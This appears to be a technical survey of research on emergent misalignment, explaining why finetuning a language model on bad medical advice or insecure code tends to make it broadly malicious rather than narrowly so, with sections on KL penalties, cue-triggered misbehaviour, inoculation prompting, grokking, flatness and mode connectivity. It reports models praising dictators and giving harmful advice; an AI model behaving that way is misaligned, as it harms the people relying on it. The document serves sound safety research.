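The learning rate can also take a language model out of the linear regime. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel solved a news-classification task about as well as finetuning did, but finetuning with Adam did not behave like the kernel. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough for the task, and that the larger, best-scoring rate led to more complex dynamics. Anguita and colleagues did not test LoRA or language models of the kind used in chatbots. But a LoRA adapter is itself a product of two matrices, so its initial scale could shift finetuning between a blended and an all-or-nothing outcome in the same way.

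## Efficiency and stability: comparing a narrow and a general solution

In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting weights. It is hard to check whether the general solution is the closer one in a language model, because ordinary finetuning on bad medical advice produces only a broadly misaligned model, with no narrow one for comparison. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a narrow solution and measured both in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025).

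### Confining bad advice to medicine

Soligo and colleagues started with a 48-layer chat model and a dataset of 6,000 medical questions with harmful answers. They first tried to make the model learn only the medical behaviour by mixing in good advice from other domains. In the two-feature linear model, one harmless example from outside medicine rules out the general solution, but the language model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical answers made up only a sixth of the data. At lower shares, it learned neither behaviour well.

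Dilution can look far more effective with other data. After Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. The code may have been easier to keep separate because a request for code looks nothing like ordinary conversation, whereas medical and financial advice have much the same form. This difference in form can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also kept poisoned fish recipes separate from harmless recipes of the same form. The two groups also used different models, which may matter.

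Soligo and colleagues then penalised changes outside medicine directly. They minimised

L(θ) + λ·D(θ),

where L is the usual loss on the bad medical answers and D is the KL divergence between the original and the finetuned model on other domains. To get examples for D, they had GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its good and its bad answer, as a closely parallel case in a field such as finance. The choice of data for D matters. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* describes a KL penalty computed on the training data itself (the 2025 paper treats it as one of several defences), and such a penalty also discourages the medical answers that the model is supposed to learn.

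With the penalty on other domains, the model gave bad medical advice about as often as after ordinary finetuning, but none of its answers to the general questions were misaligned.

| Training | Bad medical answers | Misaligned general answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other domains | up to 65% | 0% |

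A model can score 0% on the general questions even though it has weakly learned the general behaviour. With a smaller λ, Soligo and colleagues obtained models that scored 0% at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight change. If a model starts with log-odds of −6 for a harmful answer to a general question and finetuning adds 1.5, the probability of a harmful answer is 1.1%, which a small sample can easily miss. If the effect grows in proportion to the weight change, tripling the change raises the probability to 18%. With a larger λ, rescaling revealed no misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues used these models for their comparison.

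Rescaling does not test for misbehaviour that depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when it was told in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to format its output as a Python string. A medical model that scores 0% on the general questions might likewise misbehave when one of them mentions a hospital.

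### Efficiency

Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general solution in three forms, all at layer 24. The smallest was a steering vector, which shifts the activations by the same amount for every prompt. The second was a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the activation, so its effect can vary with the prompt. The third was a rank-32 adapter, which adds the sum of 32 such terms.

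The steering vector applies the same shift whether or not the prompt is medical. If it produces bad advice only on medical questions, the later layers must respond to that shift differently when the prompt is medical. Training therefore doesn't always need to build a new detector for medical questions to reach a narrow solution, since the solution can rely on how the pretrained layers already process medical text.

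Soligo and colleagues define efficiency as the ability to reach a low loss with a small parameter norm. If finetuning changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, one can scale the change by a factor s and plot the training loss at θ₀ + sΔ against the norm s‖Δ‖. For an adapter, it makes sense to use the norm of the product BA, because doubling B and halving A changes their separate norms but leaves the model unchanged. Measures of flatness face the same problem. The narrow solutions typically had their lowest loss at a larger norm than the general solutions of the same form. Even at that norm, their loss was higher. Soligo wrote in a comment that adapters at all layers gave similar results.

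A commenter pointed out that part of this result follows from the method. The general solution G is trained to minimise the medical loss L alone, and the narrow solution N to minimise L plus a penalty. If both runs reach their minimum, L(G) ≤ L(N) whatever the two models have learned. The size of the gap is still informative, because if a narrow solution could match L(G) without changing the model in other domains, it would also minimise the penalised loss and the gap would be zero. So the idealised assumption that a narrow and a general solution can have exactly the same loss seems to fail for these adapters.

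However, the penalty discourages every change outside medicine, including harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote the bad medical answers, so finetuning presumably also teaches the model some of GPT-4o's phrasing, which the penalty discourages outside medicine too. Some of the gap in loss may therefore come from confining a writing style to medicine. Training on good medical advice with and without the penalty would show how much.

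The smaller norm of the general solution is also less surprising than it looks. In the linear model, any other solution that fits the data is larger than the one that training reaches from zero. The sign of the difference is therefore settled in advance, but its size is not. In the two-feature example, the solution that training reaches has norm 1/√(1 + a²), while the narrow one has norm 1/a. The output outside medicine is

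1/(1 + a²) = 1 − (norm reached by training / norm of the narrow solution)².

For a = 0.5, the two norms are 0.89 and 2, and the output outside medicine is 0.8. For a = 3, the norms are 0.32 and 0.33, and the output is 0.1. If language models behaved similarly, the ratio of the norms would indicate how far the behaviour spreads. Soligo and colleagues show which solution is more efficient on one medical dataset, but they do not test whether a larger gap in efficiency goes with a wider spread.

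### Stability

Their first test of stability adds noise to the finetuned parameters. For a steering vector or an adapter matrix x, they compute

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ has that length too, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the noise turns the change in a new direction without making it larger. At ε = 0.5, the angle is 30 degrees. The training loss of the narrow solution rose faster than that of the general solution in all three forms.

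This test overlaps with the efficiency test, because the noise is proportional to the size of x. For small ε, the parameters move by about ε‖x‖. Near a minimum whose curvature along y is h, the loss rises by about ½hε²‖x‖². At the same ε, the loss of a narrow solution with twice the norm would rise four times as much, even if the loss surface around it were no more sharply curved. Adding the same absolute amount of noise to both solutions would separate the effect of norm from the effect of curvature.

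For the second test, Soligo and colleagues continued training the narrow solutions on the medical data without the KL penalty. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution. This does not follow from efficiency alone. In the linear model with squared error, the narrow solution fits the medical data exactly, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change, even though a smaller solution exists. With cross-entropy, some gradient always remains, and it strengthens the shared feature along with the domain feature, so the behaviour would spread outside medicine again, though slowly.

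Removing the penalty should move the model somewhat, because a penalised solution settles where the gradients of the penalty and the medical loss balance. The model could have moved to a better narrow solution, but it moved to the general one. This makes resumed training the most convincing of the tests, since it shows where gradient descent goes when the model is already narrow. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, so neither solution traps training permanently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that changing the learning schedule did not lead to a meaningfully different minimum.

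Soligo and colleagues also looked for the directions in which the steering vectors changed during training. Raising λ mainly suppressed the first principal component, the direction in which the training paths varied most. The first three components together accounted for 79% of the variance but could not reproduce the misaligned behaviour, so it is hard to call the first one the direction of general misalignment.

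General misalignment is easiest to produce with an adapter in the middle of the network, roughly layers 20 to 28. Soligo wrote that a single adapter at layer 29, 30 or 31 seems able to produce a narrow solution, although the model then gives little bad medical advice. A comparison at layer 24 therefore doesn't establish that the general solution is easier to learn at every layer.

If the narrow solution is the second-best way to fit the data, training should find it when the general one is blocked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a different way of blocking the general solution in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. Before any finetuning, Nadaf compared the model's activations on identical answers under system prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Nadaf then removed the main directions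 in which the activations differed throughout finetuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Perhaps giving bad advice in a single domain depends on the same distinction between reckless and cautious speakers, so removing it blocks both solutions. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues lets the model use that distinction within medicine, which may be why their model learned the narrow solution and Nadaf's did not. This explanation is tentative because Nadaf's result comes from one model.

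### An imperfect "if medical" gate

Some readers of the update were surprised that the general solution had lower loss, since giving malicious answers about finance does not improve the fit to medical data. Turner suggested in a comment that the narrow solution has higher loss because it must in effect check whether a question is medical before giving bad advice. If this "if medical" gate sometimes fails, the model assigns a very low probability to the bad answer in the training data, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

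The numbers can work out this way even if the narrow model is better on average. Suppose the general model gives the right token (the one in the supplied answer) a probability of 0.6 on every question. Its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms. The narrow model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 on 90% of questions, but only 0.01 on the remaining 10%, where its gate fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.72, but its loss is

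0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.66 nats.

The failures alone contribute 0.46 nats. With the same probabilities, the narrow model would have the lower loss if its gate failed on fewer than about 6.6% of questions. Turner said he was not yet claiming that this happens, and the team had not yet run experiments on how unlikely individual answers are under each model.

One commenter asked why the gate would fail at all, since language models recognise medical questions very well and the gate could err on the side of "yes" in doubtful cases. That would avoid the high-loss failures without pushing the model towards misaligned answers to non-medical questions, such as naming Hitler as a dinner guest.

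This objection is serious for ordinary finetuning. All the training questions are medical, so a gate that also opens for finance doesn't raise the training loss, and "be harmful to anyone who asks for advice" should fit the data as well as being harmful everywhere. The objection is weaker for the penalised models, because GPT-4o wrote the penalty examples to resemble the medical ones closely, and a gate that opened too readily would raise the penalty. Gate failures might therefore explain why the narrow solution had a higher loss, but not why ordinary finetuning makes a model malicious in conversations unrelated to advice.

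Another commenter replied that the gate need not fail outright. If a user asks about a pain in the jaw, the model may assign only 95% probability to the question being medical rather than dental. It then has to split its probability between bad and good advice, whereas a generally misaligned model can put all of it on bad advice. If this split multiplies the probability of the right token by 0.95, it adds −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats to the loss on that token. If one question in ten is this doubtful, the average increase is only 0.005 nats. A difference this small could still steer training when nothing opposes it, but it would not explain a large gap in loss.

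There is some evidence that learned gates can open partway. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model behaves well without the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that other prompts revive the suppressed behaviour more strongly the closer their activations are to those of the training prompt. One could test the explanation on the medical models by comparing the two solutions' losses on individual questions. The narrow solution should do worst, relative to the general one, on the training questions that look least medical. Its extra loss should also be concentrated in the first few words of each answer, because in supervised finetuning the model predicts every later word with the beginning of the bad answer already in its context.

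A third commenter thought the way the data was made explained much of the result. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers under a common system prompt that asked for subtle misalignment. A model may learn that two-sentence instruction more easily than a conditional policy, which would need a slightly longer instruction. In the commenter's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when the prompt contains a password. If so, misalignment should spread less when the training data has a less uniform origin. Wang and colleagues saw more limited misalignment with human-written data, which is consistent with this prediction. However, the system prompt also told GPT-4o to keep the misalignment narrow, so learning the whole instruction would not explain why a model praises dictators.

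### Giving the model an easier gate

If a medical gate is inefficient because medical questions are hard to identify with certainty, an unmistakable marker in the training data should make the model more likely to learn the narrow solution. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports a small experiment on this. Its author finetuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice, with the same odd system prompt in every training example. The prompt was "MEDICAL QUERY" in one run and the meaningless phrase "FLAMINGO BURRITO" in another.

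Without the marker, both models were almost as well aligned on non-medical questions as the original model. With the marker, they were about as misaligned as a model finetuned in the ordinary way. The gate explanation predicts both results. But the models also gave bad medical advice whether or not the marker was present, which the explanation does not predict. The marker identifies the training examples perfectly, so a model that has learned to use it gains nothing from also learning to recognise medical questions. The author does not explain this result.

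The linear model gives a similar pattern without a gate. If we add a third feature for the marker, and all three features have size 1 in the training data, gradient descent spreads the change equally over three features instead of two. With the same starting log-odds (−6) and final training probability (99%) as in the earlier example, a general question without the marker gets a harmful answer 8% of the time, instead of 33%. A medical question without the marker gets a harmful answer 74% of the time, because two of its three features are present.

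The linear model doesn't match the experiment exactly. It also gives 74% for a general question with the marker, well above the 33% after ordinary finetuning, but the experiment found about the same level of misalignment in both cases. Still, a marker can reduce general misalignment just by taking up part of the change that would otherwise go to the shared feature, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were avoiding an unreliable gate. The experiment also had only one training run per setting.

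### Circuit efficiency in grokking

Researchers had already used efficiency to explain grokking, another case in which training moves from one solution to another. A small network first reaches perfect accuracy on its training data while doing badly on new inputs. Much later, with no change in the data, it begins to do well on new inputs too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) attributes this to competition between a circuit, or internal mechanism, that memorises the training examples and another that computes the answer by a general method.

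Their training objective is

cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where the second term, weight decay, penalises large weights. As in the linear classifier, cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits (the scores that the network turns into probabilities) apart even after every answer is correct. The more efficient circuit produces a given logit with a smaller parameter norm, so training can lower the total by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

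A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should need a larger norm as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer on new examples, so its norm should stay the same. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer networks. They forced some networks to memorise by giving them random labels, and used large datasets to obtain networks that only generalised. For a given logit, the norm of the memorising networks rose with dataset size, but the norm of the generalising networks did not. The results varied considerably between random seeds.

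The theory also predicted that a network that has learned to generalise should return to memorising if it keeps training on only a small part of its data, which nobody had reported before. Varma and colleagues found that accuracy on new inputs dropped sharply once the remaining dataset was small enough. As the theory required, the strength of weight decay did not affect the dataset size at which this happened. They also expected that near this critical size a network might settle on a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended with middling accuracy. These are better tests of efficiency than the comparison of the medical models, because the predictions came first and could have failed.

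The reason training favours the generalising circuit does not apply to emergent misalignment. A narrow medical solution also gives bad answers to medical questions it has never seen, so it is not a memorising circuit. Adding medical examples should therefore not increase the norm it needs, and there should be no critical number of examples at which training switches from the narrow solution to the general one.

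Memorisation may explain another result, though. Soligo and colleagues also obtained narrowly misaligned models without a penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. At rank 1, 5 examples were sometimes enough to cause broad misalignment. There seems to be a critical dataset size, above which misalignment can become broad, that grows with the adapter's capacity to memorise. But the narrow models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often than the penalised ones, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin, so memorising a few examples is a poor substitute for learning the narrow behaviour.

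Varma and colleagues call their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because grokking can occur without weight decay. A typical finetuning run is also too short for weight decay to have much effect. The flamingo experiment used a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In AdamW, the version of Adam commonly used with weight decay, these settings shrink each weight by one part in ten million per step, or 0.004% over 400 steps. If finetuning favours solutions with a small norm, the preference must come almost entirely from gradient descent.

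Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is harder to define outside small tasks, because a realistic network combines many circuits and no single one fits the data perfectly. They also assume that there are no circuits between the memorising and the generalising ones. But there are many policies between giving bad medical advice and general malice, such as giving bad advice on any subject, and comparing the two extremes does not show which of these policies training would produce.

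### The cost of measuring first

Measuring efficiency and stability as Soligo and colleagues do requires training both solutions. Ordinary finetuning produces the general solution, and a few questions are then enough to reveal that it is misaligned. To train the narrow solution, a developer must also know which behaviour to hold fixed outside the training domain and have examples of it. The metrics can help explain a result, but developers can't use them in this form to predict one before finetuning.

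A developer might be able to forecast how far a full finetune would spread a behaviour by training a narrow and a general steering vector on the new dataset and measuring the gap between their norms. This would take less compute than finetuning, because a steering vector has only as many numbers as the model has activations at one layer, typically a few thousand. The steering vectors and both kinds of adapter ranked the two solutions in the same order, which is encouraging, but all three pairs come from the same kind of medical data, on which the general solution did better every time. Testing the forecast would require datasets that spread the behaviour to different degrees, including some on which ordinary finetuning stays narrow, to see whether the gap is smaller there.

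## Flatness, norm and other measures of the loss surface

Comparing efficiency and stability requires two trained models, one narrow and one general. Long before emergent misalignment was discovered, researchers looked for a number they could compute from a single trained network and its training data to indicate how well the network does on new inputs. Many of the candidates describe the size of the weights or the loss surface (the training loss as a function of the weights) around the point where training stopped.

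### Why flat and small solutions looked promising

The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on the training data, so its low points lie in slightly different places. If the training loss is flat around the final weights, a small shift of the surface barely raises the loss there. At the bottom of a steep ravine, the same shift can raise it a lot. Sharpness puts a number on this by disturbing the weights. In the notation of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, the simplest versions are

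average-case sharpness = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), for random noise δ of standard deviation ρ,

worst-case sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ no longer than ρ.

At a minimum of the loss and for small ρ, average-case sharpness equals ρ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along all the weights, and worst-case sharpness equals ρ²/2 times the largest curvature in any direction.

Gradient descent also tends to end in flat minima because its steps are unstable in sharp ones. Along a direction with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. A larger learning rate therefore rules out more sharp minima.

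The argument for a small norm comes from linear classifiers. If the weights w give every training example a score of at least 1, the error rate on new examples of the same kind has an upper limit, which is lower when ‖w‖ is smaller. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that multiplying w by ten after training leaves every classification, and so the error rate, unchanged but makes this limit much higher. A small norm goes with a low error rate here because data with a wide margin produce both.

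### One model, many sets of weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a similar objection to flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They showed that networks built from a common type of unit have equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharp minima. LoRA adapters have the same property. The smallest possible adapter has one number b in B and one number a in A. Suppose the data require ba = 1.

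| | b = 1, a = 1 | b = 10, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 1 |
| Squared norm of the factors | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product after adding 0.1 to each factor | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Product after raising each factor by 10% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Both adapters compute the same output for every input, but the second looks far worse when measured by the norm of its factors or by its sensitivity to noise of a fixed size. With a loss of ½(ba − 1)², the largest curvature is a² + b², which is also the squared norm. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 could therefore stay at the first adapter but not at the second, where the learning rate must be below about 0.02. Fixed-size sharpness affects where training can stop, even when it has no bearing on how the resulting model behaves.

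The usual fix is to make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight, which gives a measure called adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this measure stays the same when individual weights are multiplied by constants, as long as the network's function doesn't change. This includes the rescaling in the table above, as well as doubling one of the two matrices that compute attention scores while halving the other.

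Relative noise does not account for changes that mix weights with one another. *W2T* (2026) explains that replacing (B, A) with (BG, G⁻¹A), for any invertible r × r matrix G, leaves the product of a rank-r adapter unchanged. For example, a rank-2 adapter with B = (1, 0) and A = (1, 1) has product 1, and mixing the columns can turn it into B = (1, 2) and A = (−1, 1), which has the same product. If each entry may change by up to 10%, the first product can rise to 1.21 and the second to 1.61, so the second adapter looks sharper even though the two are equivalent. Soligo and colleagues scaled the noise they used on the medical models to the norm of a whole matrix, which stays the same when the columns are rotated but changes when a single column is stretched.

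Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that symmetries of this kind in the attention mechanism are why earlier studies found only a weak link between flatness and generalisation in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They redefine sharpness to ignore directions in weight space that don't change the network's output. For LoRA, it is simpler to work with the product BA, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls the most direct way to avoid the problem in training.

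The symmetry also affects training for flatness. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights where the highest nearby loss is low. According to *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024), it pushes the two factors of a LoRA adapter towards equal norms. Going from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) would therefore count as an improvement, even though the model would not change.

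### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function, offers a measure that in principle avoids the objection, the local learning coefficient λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and does not depend on w₂, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that, in general, λ is d/2 when the data determine all d weights, and every direction that the data leave free lowers it.

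For the adapter with ba = 1, the low-loss region is a thin band along a curve. The band is about seven times thinner at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but it shrinks at the same rate as the loss threshold is lowered, so λ is ½ at both points. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't change λ.

The coefficient matters for a Bayesian learner, which assigns each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. After n examples, the total probability of the region around a minimum with average loss L is roughly proportional to exp(−nL)·n^(−λ). *Patterning* (2026) concludes that, among solutions of equal loss, such a learner favours the one with the lowest λ. With 6,000 examples, a λ lower by 10 would make up for a loss higher by about 0.015 nats per example. However, finetuning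 by gradient descent moves the weights only a short distance from one starting point, and it is not guaranteed to end where a Bayesian learner would put most of its probability.

Estimating λ brings some of the old trouble back. The standard estimate, in the form that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives for transformers, is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where w* is the trained model and the average runs over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The setting β controls how strongly the draws avoid high loss, and γ how strongly they stay near w*. This is a kind of average-case sharpness with noise that avoids steep directions. But the pull towards w* uses ordinary distance, which does depend on how one writes the weights.

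*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that with the usual γ, the draws move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, and that with γ large enough to prevent this, the draws reflect only the pull toward the trained weights. A rank-1 adapter has far fewer parameters, so an estimate over the adapter alone might be more reliable.

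### The large tests on image classifiers

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 networks on the same small photographs in ten classes, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and optimiser. They stopped training each network once its loss reached 0.01, since otherwise differences in fit to the training data could have predicted the result by themselves.

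For each of about 40 measures, Jiang and colleagues computed Kendall's rank correlation τ with the generalisation gap, which is the error on new images minus the error on the training images. τ is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order, and 0 if there is no relation. A measure that depended only on a network's depth would score 0.362, so they added a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

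| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the largest singular value of each layer | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm (summed over routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, fixed-size noise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative noise | 0.48 | 0.52 |

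Sharpness under relative noise predicted generalisation best, and its correlation was positive for all seven settings. The norm of the weights was almost useless as a predictor, and networks that had moved farther from their starting weights tended to generalise better. This is compatible with the result that gradient descent finds the nearest solution in a linear model, because that result compares different solutions to one training problem, whereas these networks also differed in depth, dropout and learning rate. So when two runs used different settings, a smaller weight change is not a sign of better generalisation.

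Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging, because a theory that is right on average can still be wrong in every run of some experiment. They tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten training runs per setting, and recorded how often each measure put the two settings in the wrong order. Every measure ordered at least one pair wrongly in all runs. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. None was reliable when depth or width changed, though the norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. This worst-case test is more relevant than the average to someone deciding about one model and one dataset, because that person faces a single comparison.

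### New data of the same kind, and data of another kind

Both studies used test images from the same source as the training images. The equivalent test for the medical models would use new medical questions, on which the narrow and general solutions both do well. That test would not measure whether a model also gives harmful answers about finance, and the training data do not specify whether the model should.

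In the two-feature linear model, flatness does not distinguish the general solution (1, 0) from the narrow solution (0, 1/a), even though the output outside medicine is 1 for the general solution and 0 for the narrow one. The training loss is ½(w₁ + a·w₂ − 1)², and its curvature depends on the inputs but not on the weights, so noise of a fixed size raises the loss equally at every solution. Noise proportional to the weights also affects the two solutions equally, because each has one non-zero weight, and changing that weight by 10% changes the output on medical questions by 10%. The local learning coefficient is ½ for both.

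Flatness and norm can disagree in the version with changing features, where each weight is a product v·w. When a = 0.5 and v and w are equal, the general solution has a squared norm of 2 and the narrow solution has a squared norm of 4, but small noise of a fixed size raises the narrow solution's loss by only half as much as the general solution's. A forecast based on norm would therefore favour the general solution, while one based on flatness would favour the narrow solution.

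Andriushchenko and colleagues studied this kind of model on data with many uncorrelated features. With suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness became the sum of the absolute weights, and worst-case sharpness became the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to error when only a few features matter, while the largest weight suits data in which many features matter about equally. In their experiment with few relevant features, the two measures could rank the trained models in opposite orders. They conclude that no sharpness measure is right for every kind of data.

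They also tested adaptive sharpness on finetuned models. One set consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, nearly all of them finetuned on ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not identify the best models on new ImageNet photographs. On three shifted collections, which included sketches and artistic renditions, the flatter models consistently made more errors. This is likely because a high learning rate leads to flatter minima but also changes the pretrained features more, and those features had made the model robust to such shifts.

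Their other finetuning experiment is closer to narrow finetuning, because the models fit the same data about equally well but differed on other data. It used 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, finetuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed varied. The copies did almost equally well on new sentence pairs of the same kind, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on pairs written to expose models that merely look for shared words. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

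Flatness predicts performance on shifted data in some settings. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports moderate to strong correlations between the two on five of six datasets outside the training domain. In that task, each recording is either genuine or fake, whatever dataset it comes from, so the shifted data still have right answers that a robust model can find, whereas there is no such right answer for choosing between the narrow and the general solution.

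Even with right answers, generalising well to other data may not be a single property. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed language models from two families through finetuning and scored them on several shifted test sets. After controlling for performance on the training domain, they found that scores on two test sets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. Where the correlation is negative, a measure that predicts a good result on one test set will tend to mislead about the other.

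### Flatness in finetuned language models

Work on flatness in language models is recent. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) says that hardly anyone had examined the link between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses flatness to forecast the result of finetuning before the full training run. It trains the model briefly on the new dataset, adds random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and uses the average rise in loss as one of its signals. Smaller rises went with smoother training and better accuracy. The forecast could save a company a wasted run, but it predicts how well finetuning will work, so it addresses the first of the two questions.

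*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines whether finetuning damages a model's existing abilities. It reports that performance hardly changes within a region around the trained weights but collapses outside it, and that larger models tolerate more random noise in their weights. However, the loss surface is always steep in the worst directions, and finetuning on adversarial data moves the weights nearly along those directions. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence of how well it will withstand finetuning on a particular dataset.

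Chen and colleagues also prove that the size of the region limits how much any finetuning can degrade performance. This limit is more useful for capability loss than for emergent misalignment, because an emergently misaligned model typically remains coherent and can still do its tasks.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that the longer models are pretrained, the more sensitive they become to changes in their weights. The same finetuning data could therefore have larger side effects on a model that was pretrained for longer. This might explain some of the differences between models finetuned on the same insecure code, but nobody has tested it on those models.

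### Whether a straight line stays at low loss

Another way to use the loss surface is to compare two finetuned models with each other. Two solutions θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The height of the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks that share the early part of their training usually have no loss barrier between them. Finetuned copies of one pretrained model share all of pretraining, so we would expect the same of them.

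*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports exceptions. Its BERT models come from the same collection of runs in which Andriushchenko and colleagues later found sharpness uninformative. Some of these models treat "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat", because the two sentences share their main words. Juneja and colleagues took the five models that relied least on this shortcut and the five that relied on it most. Models within each group were mostly connected, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier. The barrier appeared in the loss on ordinary sentence pairs, with no pairs designed to expose the shortcut.

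They measured the highest barrier on any segment of the line between every pair of models in the collection. Grouping the models by these barriers produced two clusters. Models in one cluster took account of sentence structure, while those in the other treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the shortcut test much better than its sharpness did. Models trained on a second task, spotting paraphrased questions, also formed distinct clusters. On that task, models near the middle of a cluster moved deeper into it during training, while some near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. Comparing a central model with the others early in training might therefore show which rule it will end up with.

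The method needs several finetuned models, and it groups them without showing what each group does, so someone still has to think of a test that tells the groups apart. The clusters also differed in ordinary test performance, which alone could have revealed part of the result. Plain distance between the weights behaved much like the barrier measure, so the barriers may add little information beyond the distance between the two groups.

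LoRA's reparametrisation problem also affects interpolation. The factors (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply to 1, but their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies to 3.025, so the line between two copies of the same model crosses a barrier. Interpolating the product BA avoids this. Two models can also behave differently without a barrier between them. For example, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on a low-loss line between a model that answers directly and one that reasons at length first to make usable models in between.

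A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* asked whether a low-loss path connects the narrow and general medical solutions. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty, the narrow models returned to the general solution, so there is at least one path, possibly curved, with no barrier too high for gradient descent to cross. Among the BERT runs, by contrast, only some of those near the boundary between clusters drifted from one cluster towards the other.

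There may be no separate, well-aligned basin that ordinary finetuning can easily reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none achieved better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

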